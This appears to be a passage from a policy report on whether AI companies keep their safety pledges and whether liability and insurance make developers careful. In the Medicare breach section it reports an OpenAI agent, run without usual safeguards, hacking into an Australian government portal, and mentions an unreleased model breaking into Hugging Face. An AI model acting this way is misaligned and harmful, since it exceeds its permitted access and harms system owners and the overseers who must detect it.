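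Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the decision. It said its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but a slower laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The company also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

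The difficulty of the safeguards is a weak reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. Competition is a better reason, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, in which case it gives up a lot for very little safety. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. By its own account, the change since then was that it no longer expected governments to help coordinate the stricter safeguards any time soon.

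The new policy replaces some of the hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. The policy also requires a public report on the company's risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, it changed them in public and explained why at length, which the Seoul pledge allows. That is better than quietly ignoring them, but it would be little comfort to anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise. Anthropic kept that promise while the safeguards came at what it calls "reasonable costs", and withdrew it before they became expensive.

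OpenAI had loosened its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second does loosen the policy, because a careless rival can now lower OpenAI's standard.

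OpenAI said the new version set out in more detail how it would design safeguards and check that they worked. It also promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model. It said that if it relaxed its requirements because of a rival, it would first confirm that the risks had changed and then say publicly what it was doing.

Google DeepMind and xAI made less visible changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared two 2025 versions of each company's policy.

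| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: danger level for AI that speeds up AI research | Faster than 2020–2024 rates, for example twice as fast | Faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: the written case that a model is safe | The company will update it | The company may update it if it thinks this is necessary |
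| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to do it | No commitment, though outside testers may see unredacted documents |
| xAI: telling the police about a threat | Immediately | "We may notify" |

Google DeepMind's new version also allowed it to justify a release by arguing that the model added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Google described its revision as strengthening the policy, and it did add new subjects, such as AI that manipulates people. xAI's earlier text was a draft, so the company could reasonably say that it had never finalized the stricter wording. Either company might also have better internal practices than its document describes. But it would be harder in 2026 than in early 2025 to show that Google DeepMind had broken its promises, because fewer of them are specific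 enough to break.

### OpenAI's pause

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI did so, and it also voluntarily told the White House.

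Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more details. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Many research projects involving Astra remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first model the company had placed there.

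OpenAI has paused parts of its development over safety concerns, which Fortune (2026) reports it had never done before. This is the best evidence so far that an AI company will keep an expensive promise. The pause came only a month after the Future of Life Institute had listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened their promises to pause, so a company can still pause after weakening its promise to do so.

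It is less clear that the promise caused the pause. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident, but a company in its position might well have paused without any written policy. The pause was also fairly short for the training that affected products, and OpenAI released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

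OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are reaching danger levels that were hypothetical when the company set most of them in 2023. Anthropic rewrote its policy at a similar point. If OpenAI's new framework still requires a pause at the critical level, the promise would be more credible than the original, because OpenAI would have renewed it knowing roughly what the company would lose by pausing.

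Anthropic has also given up money over a public commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute also criticises Anthropic for having abandoned an earlier ban on military uses, so the limits it defended were narrower than its original ones.

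### Late and missing documents

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 required almost no interpretation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one by November 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and Mistral, to publish one.

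The companies that missed the deadline apparently lost very little by it. In the terms used earlier, q was close to 100% but F was close to zero. When breaking a promise has no consequences, companies can break it even if keeping it would take only some staff time.

The twelve published frameworks were mostly thin. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without developing new practices.

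Safety reports on individual models have also come late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later. Google said the release had been experimental. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a safety report.

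OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release". This promise has the same loophole, because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, and that classification doesn't help customers judge whether GPT-4.1 is safe.

### The 2023 promises, scored one by one

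Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of the 2023 pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They used excerpts from the pledge to turn its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

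A company got a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, giving 480 scores each. They agreed on 75.6% of these, and the whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, but it had also had the least time, about five months. The average was 53.3%. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

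| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report publicly on what systems can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Have people attack systems to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two scores for model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero while the detailed tables give it full marks. Either score is the lowest of the eight.

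The highest score, for marking audio and images, is inflated because companies that make neither got full credit. The eight companies that do make such content averaged 83.9%, which would still be the highest score in the table.

The results for testing are more worrying. Only half of the companies had published evidence that outsiders had attacked their systems to look for weaknesses, and only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the pledge. The promise about society's greatest challenges also scored just 35%, partly because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

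A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight promises committed the companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct pointed the opposite way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores therefore probably favour companies that publicise their efforts over those that do the same work quietly.

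### The Medicare breach

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because it had agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to its models. But in 2026, almost three months passed before Australia's government heard that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, an agent that OpenAI was using internally, without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records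 or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't arrive until September 10. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the government made the breach public on September 24 (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

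The need to search through billions of runs plausibly explains the first eight weeks of the delay, though it also means that nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in when it happened. It doesn't explain the next four weeks, when the company had already recorded the incident. The government was partly to blame for the final nine days, although an email to a named official would probably have arrived sooner.

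OpenAI may not have broken any pledge. In 2023 it promised to "work toward" sharing information about safety risks with governments, but that promise set no deadline and didn't require warning the owner of a system that an AI agent had broken into. The Accord wouldn't clearly have required an earlier email either, because reports under it go to the company's own directors.

### New conduct or old habits?

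Some of the promises that companies kept probably didn't change their behavior. All sixteen companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them, so the first group's two-month head start can't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched what the first group was already doing.

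Anthropic argues that its policy changed what it did. It says the 2023 version led it to develop better filters for blocking dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own. This is a self-assessment, but a specific one, and the filters did not exist when Anthropic made the promise. The rival policies are weaker evidence, because all three companies faced the same public pressure in 2023.

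New laws make it harder to isolate the effect of pledges. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices meet California and European Union requirements, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute notes that several developers published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A company that publishes a framework in 2026 may be keeping its Seoul pledge, obeying a law, or both. Practices that no law requires are therefore better evidence of whether pledges have an effect.

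To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, before and after the pledge, much as economists did for the 33/50 pollution programme. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their data can't support this comparison. They recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they did for each promise and whether any of it was new.

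Company records could show more than public documents, especially dated budgets for safety work, lists of planned tests with records of which ones staff ran, and minutes of meetings about whether to delay a release. If OpenAI's minutes from August showed that managers wanted to continue training Astra but paused because of the framework, that would be strong evidence that the promise mattered. If they had already decided to pause for commercial or political reasons, the framework only described their decision.

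Researchers will at least have a rough baseline for the Accord in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. OpenAI already had a board committee that could overturn management's safety decisions, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia scored 10% or less for that kind of oversight. A board committee could therefore be a real change at Nvidia or Meta, though not at OpenAI. Anthropic had already promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. The auditors could make the comparison much more reliable by recording in their first reports which controls each company had in September, before it signed.

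## How well does liability make developers take care?

A developer can owe damages for harm it causes even if it has never signed a pledge. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to look for risks and test for them before release. The strength of that incentive depends mainly on whether victims can win in court and whether the company could pay the damages.

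### Shavell's four criteria

Economists usually start with Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, who compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions and pays if someone gets hurt. Under safety regulation, officials decide in advance which precautions it must take. Shavell gave four criteria for choosing between them:

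- Knowledge. If companies understand their risks better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- Ability to pay. A company that could not pay for all the harm has too little to lose, which favours regulation.
- Chance of a lawsuit. A company that victims can't identify, or won't bother to sue, also has too little to lose.
- Administrative cost. Courts have work to do only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to inspect everyone all the time.

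Shavell thought liability should deal with most ordinary accidents, but the law should directly regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that society generally gains from using both. A regulator that can't tell risky companies from safe ones can set a modest minimum standard for all, and the fear of lawsuits can push the riskier ones to do more.

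### Pirrong's case for liability

In September 2026, the economist Craig Pirrong applied these criteria to AI in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* and concluded that they heavily favour liability.

He argues that developers understand their models far better than any official could, and that liability gives them a strong reason to learn more. He is mostly right about the models, but a company that knows more than its regulator can still know too little. Anthropic took about three months to find out that its test machines were connected to the internet, and OpenAI didn't notice at the time that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. Governments may also know more than developers about some dangers outside the laboratory, such as which terrorist groups are trying to obtain a pathogen.

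The effect of liability also depends on how large a company believes the risk is, and the company may be wrong. In the earlier invented example, safeguards costing $200 million a year cut the yearly chance of a $30 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If the developer wrongly thought the safeguards cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.25%, it would value them at only $75 million a year, even with full liability. There is some reason to expect errors in this direction. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suspects that the company most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger.

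Pirrong concedes that the second criterion might favour regulation, since no company could pay for the end of humanity. But he argues that nobody should take the executives' warnings at face value, and that officials don't personally bear the cost of accidents either. The first argument matters less than it seems, because a company can run out of money in a disaster far smaller than extinction. The second is fair, since a company's inability to pay doesn't prove that a regulator would do better.

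He quickly dismisses the third criterion ("In the US legal system? As if!") and worries more about baseless lawsuits. That is reasonable when everyone can see the harm, but some victims don't know they have been harmed. Services Australia learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and it could hardly have sued before then.

Some victims who know exactly what happened still have no claim. A gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for lost income alone. If an AI agent took down a cloud provider, thousands of businesses might lose income and recover none of it from the developer.

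Administrative cost seems to matter less than the other three. Pirrong points out that lawsuits cost nothing until someone is harmed, whereas taxpayers fund a regulator every year. But if a $30 billion accident led to $3 billion in legal fees, and the yearly risk of such an accident were 2%, the fees would average $60 million a year, which could pay for quite a few inspectors.

Pirrong adds a fifth consideration, the danger that companies will capture their regulator. He also thinks developers ask for regulation because they are "deathly afraid" of paying for the harm their products cause, and he takes this as further evidence in favor of liability. This evidence is weak, because an executive who sincerely expected a disaster too large for any company to pay for would also ask for regulation.

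Knowledge favours liability, while developers' limited ability to pay favours regulation for the largest accidents. The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. This assessment is much more balanced than Pirrong's verdict. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for the damage they do but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. Shavell's companion paper supports that objection.

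### When a company can't pay

The hypothetical developer would buy the safeguards if it had to pay the full $30 billion, because they would be worth $300 million a year to it (1% of $30 billion). If it could pay only $8 billion before going bankrupt, they would be worth $80 million a year, so it would not buy them. It would break even if it could pay $20 billion, because the safeguards would then be worth the $200 million a year they cost.

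These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if it had bought the safeguards, so buying them would remove the whole 2% chance of having to pay, rather than half of it.

| Most the developer could pay | Yearly value of safeguards, strict liability | Yearly value of safeguards, negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $300m | $600m |
| $20bn | $200m | $400m |
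| $15bn | $150m | $300m |
| $8bn | $80m | $160m |

Under negligence, the break-even point falls to $10 billion. A developer that could pay $15 billion would buy the safeguards under negligence but not under strict liability, even though some people see strict liability as the tougher rule. But negligence has this advantage only if the court recognises that a reasonable developer would have bought these safeguards and the victims prove that this one didn't. Strict liability requires neither, and it also gives a developer some reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about and to run fewer dangerous systems.

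This problem gets worse as the accident gets larger. Shareholders can lose everything their company is worth, so the company's total value matters more than its cash. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, although much of that value might disappear after a disaster. Either company could probably have survived a bill of $10 billion, which is roughly what the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost worldwide, by Trout's figures. No developer could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

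There is good evidence from other industries that companies that can't pay for the accidents they cause take too little care. In an earlier paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas. When the state made it harder for producers to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy, many small ones left the business, and environmental damage fell. The leading AI developers are more like the large oil producers, which could already pay for most of the damage they might do. The Texas evidence therefore applies best to small AI companies and to very large accidents.

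In the most extreme case, no court would survive to award damages. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The leader may release a system even when the expected result is worse for the two rivals combined, under conditions the paper calls the "suicide region". If a failure would do 2D of harm to the pair in total, making the leader liable for 2D gives it the right incentive, and a smaller liability still helps. But the threat of damages for an existential catastrophe deters the leader only up to the amount it handed over beforehand. The paper therefore suggests also requiring rivals to share the prize, so that finishing first matters less.

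### Should a developer pay for its customers' attacks?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) that full liability can also be too much. In his model, AI companies sell the same service at the same price to three groups: attackers, the targets who defend against them, and productive users who are neither. An AI model that finds security flaws is one example, since a thief and a bank can both use it to search the bank's software.

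If the law makes the AI company pay for successful attacks, the company raises its price to cover the damages, and attackers and defenders both buy less. Gans finds that as long as both remain in the contest, liability doesn't change how often attacks succeed, but it has the benefit of reducing the resources the two sides waste on fighting each other.

Liability also has two drawbacks. The higher price drives away some harmless, productive users. And if the AI company compensates a bank for its losses, the bank has less reason to defend itself. A textbook contest model, in which an attacker's chance of success equals its share of the total effort, gives a sense of how large this second drawback might be. Suppose a successful attack would gain the attacker $10 million and cost the bank $30 million.

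| Average per attempted attack | Bank bears the whole loss | AI company repays $20m of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank spends on defence | $5.6m | $2.5m |
| Attacker spends | $1.9m | $2.5m |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 25% | 50% |
| Attacker's profit | $0.6m | $2.5m |

In this example, compensation doubles the chance of a successful attack. It also cuts total spending on the contest from $7.5 million to $5 million, which saves some resources even as the damage grows. Gans writes in his abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), that "Liability can improve welfare while increasing harm."

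The best level of liability balances these effects and depends on how many companies are selling. A monopolist already charges a high price, so adding the full cost of attacks to it would exclude additional productive users. Gans finds that partial liability can be right for a monopolist, but full liability never is if the service is worth providing and nobody can block the attackers. More competition can lower the best level of liability further, but only where targets still defend themselves.

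The conclusions change if companies can add guardrails that stop attackers without inconveniencing productive users. With strong competition, society does best if every company has guardrails, but each company would profit from removing its own unless liability is high enough. If the law required every company to have them, liability would add nothing in the model. A monopoly adopts guardrails once liability exceeds a certain level, but having no liability can still be best when there are many productive users.

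A second paper, *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), considers a bank that gets a new AI model before attackers do and uses the head start to repair its software. Greater liability for a breach makes the bank work harder, but attackers who expect the repairs also hurry, so the extra defence can cost more than the harm it prevents. A longer head start justifies more liability, up to full liability if it is long enough.

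Courts can lessen the compensation problem, because most US states reduce a victim's damages if the victim was careless too. A fine paid to the government would avoid it, since the bank would still bear its own loss. Gans's argument is also about customers who misuse a service. When OpenAI's own agent broke into Hugging Face, the attacker was not a customer, and charging OpenAI for the damage would not obviously have driven productive users away. The case for full liability is much stronger when a developer loses control of its own system.

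### Proving that the AI did it

A victim also has to prove what caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. The victim sees only the damage and may never learn that AI was involved.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, are more optimistic about liability. They compare it to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do. They expect that AI harms will generally be traceable to particular systems and to the companies that trained and deployed them, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

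How much evidence exists depends on the accident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records of agent runs, so evidence existed, but only the defendant had it. If someone downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, there may be no records. Even with perfect records, a victim of misuse would usually have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, and the developer could answer that the attacker would have switched to a rival's model.

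Courts have occasionally let victims recover damages without proving which company harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took a drug during pregnancy, and they could no longer tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. The rule made sense because the pills were practically identical. AI models have very different safeguards, so the same rule would make careful developers pay for the failures of careless ones.

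Another remedy is to increase the damages. If victims can prove only half of their cases, doubling the award restores the company's incentive to take care. But in the hypothetical accident, doubling would raise the award to $60 billion, and a company that can pay only $8 billion would take no more care than before.

### Near misses and shared bills

Developers can afford to pay damages for most small accidents, even when they could not for large ones. Gabriel Weil's proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) relies on this. He argues that current US law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would apply strict liability to AI and let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning an accident that did limited harm but could have been a catastrophe.

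Suppose the invented developer is ten times as likely to have a small escape as a catastrophe, and the safeguards would halve the chance of both. The developer can pay only $8 billion of the $30 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $22 billion. To make up for this, a court could impose punitive damages of $2.2 billion, a tenth of the unpaid amount, for each small escape. The safeguards would prevent one small escape every ten years on average, saving the developer $220 million a year in punitive damages. Adding the $80 million a year they already save brings the total to $300 million, the same as under full liability.

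This works in theory, but the court would have to know that one escape in ten turns into a catastrophe. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the right award would be $220 million. Few judges or jurors could tell which figure was right, and experts might disagree about it.

If a small escape did $50 million of damage, a punitive award of $2.2 billion would also be 44 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) might help the victims more. In that case, the court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

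Most states also require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement for risks too large to insure. In another piece for the institute, he accepts that the approach fails if no smaller incidents come before a catastrophe. A developer might also learn to prevent or hide small incidents without reducing the large risk. Courts could limit this problem by awarding punitive damages only when the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

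Friedman instead proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the other frontier developers would have to cover the remainder. A formula based on things like computing power and AI revenue would set each company's share, so a safer company would owe less. Friedman models this on the funds that protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

The careless developer's incentive would barely change, because it would still lose only $8 billion. The pressure would have to come from its rivals. If five other companies faced the remaining $22 billion, the safeguards would save them a total of $220 million a year. The safeguards would cost the developer $120 million a year more than they would save it, so its rivals could pay it the difference and still come out ahead. They could instead refuse to share research with the developer unless it adopted the safeguards.

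But each of the five companies would save only $44 million on average, and would prefer the other four to pay. They would also need to inspect one another closely enough to know whether each had kept the agreement. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for this kind of cooperation. On moral hazard, he points out that the public already covers the losses a company can't pay for, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object.

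US nuclear plant operators already share liability for serious accidents. After an accident at one plant, federal law can make the operators of all the others pay up to about $160 million per reactor. No accident has yet been expensive enough to trigger these payments, so there is little evidence about how the rule affects the way operators treat one another.

### Can insurers make developers careful?

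Liability insurance might be a more ordinary solution to the payment problem. A law could require the invented developer to insure itself for the full $30 billion. If the premium only covered expected claims, it would be $600 million a year without the safeguards and $300 million with them. Buying the safeguards would therefore save the developer $300 million a year on its premium, even though it could never have paid the damages itself.

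A company with only $8 billion to lose would not voluntarily buy full cover, because it expects to pay $160 million a year in damages and the cheapest policy costs $300 million. Weil and Arnold add that requiring insurance does little unless companies can be held liable. Otherwise, insurers have nothing to pay for, and premiums no longer reflect the danger.

The scheme depends on the insurer noticing the safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that it would. Their evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks. Companies usually didn't have to report attacks, so insurers lacked data, and the data they had went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged a customer's security using long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They mostly set premiums by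 revenue and type of business, so a company that improved its security often paid the same as before.

If an insurer based the hypothetical developer's premium on revenue, the safeguards would not lower it. Without insurance, the safeguards were worth $80 million to the developer. Badly priced insurance can therefore leave a developer with less reason to take care than it would have if uninsured.

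Schwarcz and Wolff also describe insurers finding it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than accidents. After a cyberattack, the insurer may send lawyers whose priority is keeping the investigation's findings out of court. This makes the company less likely to lose the case, but also less likely to learn what went wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that California was right to start by requiring developers to report risks and incidents.

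Trout replies that crude prices are still useful. A premium that rises with the number of agents a developer runs discourages reckless growth, even if it doesn't reward safeguards. In the example, the $600 million premium equals the average yearly harm, so the developer would at least have to count that harm when deciding whether to run the system at all. He also says that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. Insurers could test AI models in a similar way, and much more cheaply than they could test a nuclear reactor.

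Trout's best example is nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while the latest government report put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout says the insurers turned out to be roughly right. This is encouraging, although nuclear incidents are so rare that it is hard to judge either forecast precisely. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a developer might replace a frontier model by the time an insurer understood it.

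Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has a stake in how well insurance works. Still, in his 2025 paper, which he wrote without the company's funding, he doesn't claim that insurance always reduces harm. Insurance creates moral hazard, but an insurer may also inspect, set standards and fund safety research. These efforts can outweigh the moral hazard only if the insured company was taking too little care to begin with.

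This is less likely when the victims are customers. People avoid products they know to be dangerous, so a company faces lost sales as well as lawsuits. Bystanders have no purchases to withhold, so Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders, such as a model in testing that copies itself to other machines and commits crimes.

He doubts that the market will supply the right kind of insurance on its own. Large technology companies can insure themselves through a captive, an insurer that they own, which is hardly an independent check on them. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce standards, have developers review each other's incidents and pool safety research. They point out that most lawsuits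 end in settlements drafted by lawyers, and that these rarely establish what went wrong.

A mutual insurer resembles the nuclear industry's self-policing body, with the useful addition that members who ignored a weak performer would have to pay for its accidents. But the companies would control their own supervisor, and six developers could not cover a trillion-dollar disaster between them.

Outside investors could supply some of the money to compensate victims. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive a high rate of interest, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The cash is already there when victims need it, and investors can demand more interest if they think a developer is careless. But the market is small for this purpose. Catastrophe bonds worldwide were worth somewhat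 over $50 billion in 2025, and they mostly covered storms and earthquakes. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests combining several of these ideas for the worst risks, with government money as a backstop.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI accidents. Ordinary tort law therefore governs most of frontier AI for now, as Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar who gives a qualified defence of negligence liability, points out. The leading cases concern people who came to harm after using chatbots.

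The judge's 2025 ruling in the Character Technologies case also let the mother argue that the chatbot app was a defective product, a claim that doesn't always require proof of carelessness. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more families sued AI developers that November, according to Reti and Weil.

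A case filed in December 2025 could matter more for accidents that harm outsiders. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Software companies have long used the terms that users accept to disclaim liability, a protection that Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes as strong for decades but beginning to weaken. Adams was not the user and had never accepted OpenAI's terms, and a contract with her son would not normally bind her estate.

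The number of cases is growing quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. That month, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive. By the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* was reporting on the families' cases in a San Francisco courtroom. No jury appears to have reached a verdict against a frontier developer over a death.

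OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters while it was still defending the Florida case. Regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. Liability should also work best in cases like these, where there is an identifiable victim, a written record of the conversation and damages that the company can afford.

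Liability is harder to apply to accidents caused by rogue agents. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argued in October that the law still needed three changes before AI companies would be held responsible for what their systems do.

The European Union has gone further for consumers. Member states must write its revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to property or loss of personal data. The directive also makes cases easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the case, the court can presume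 that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

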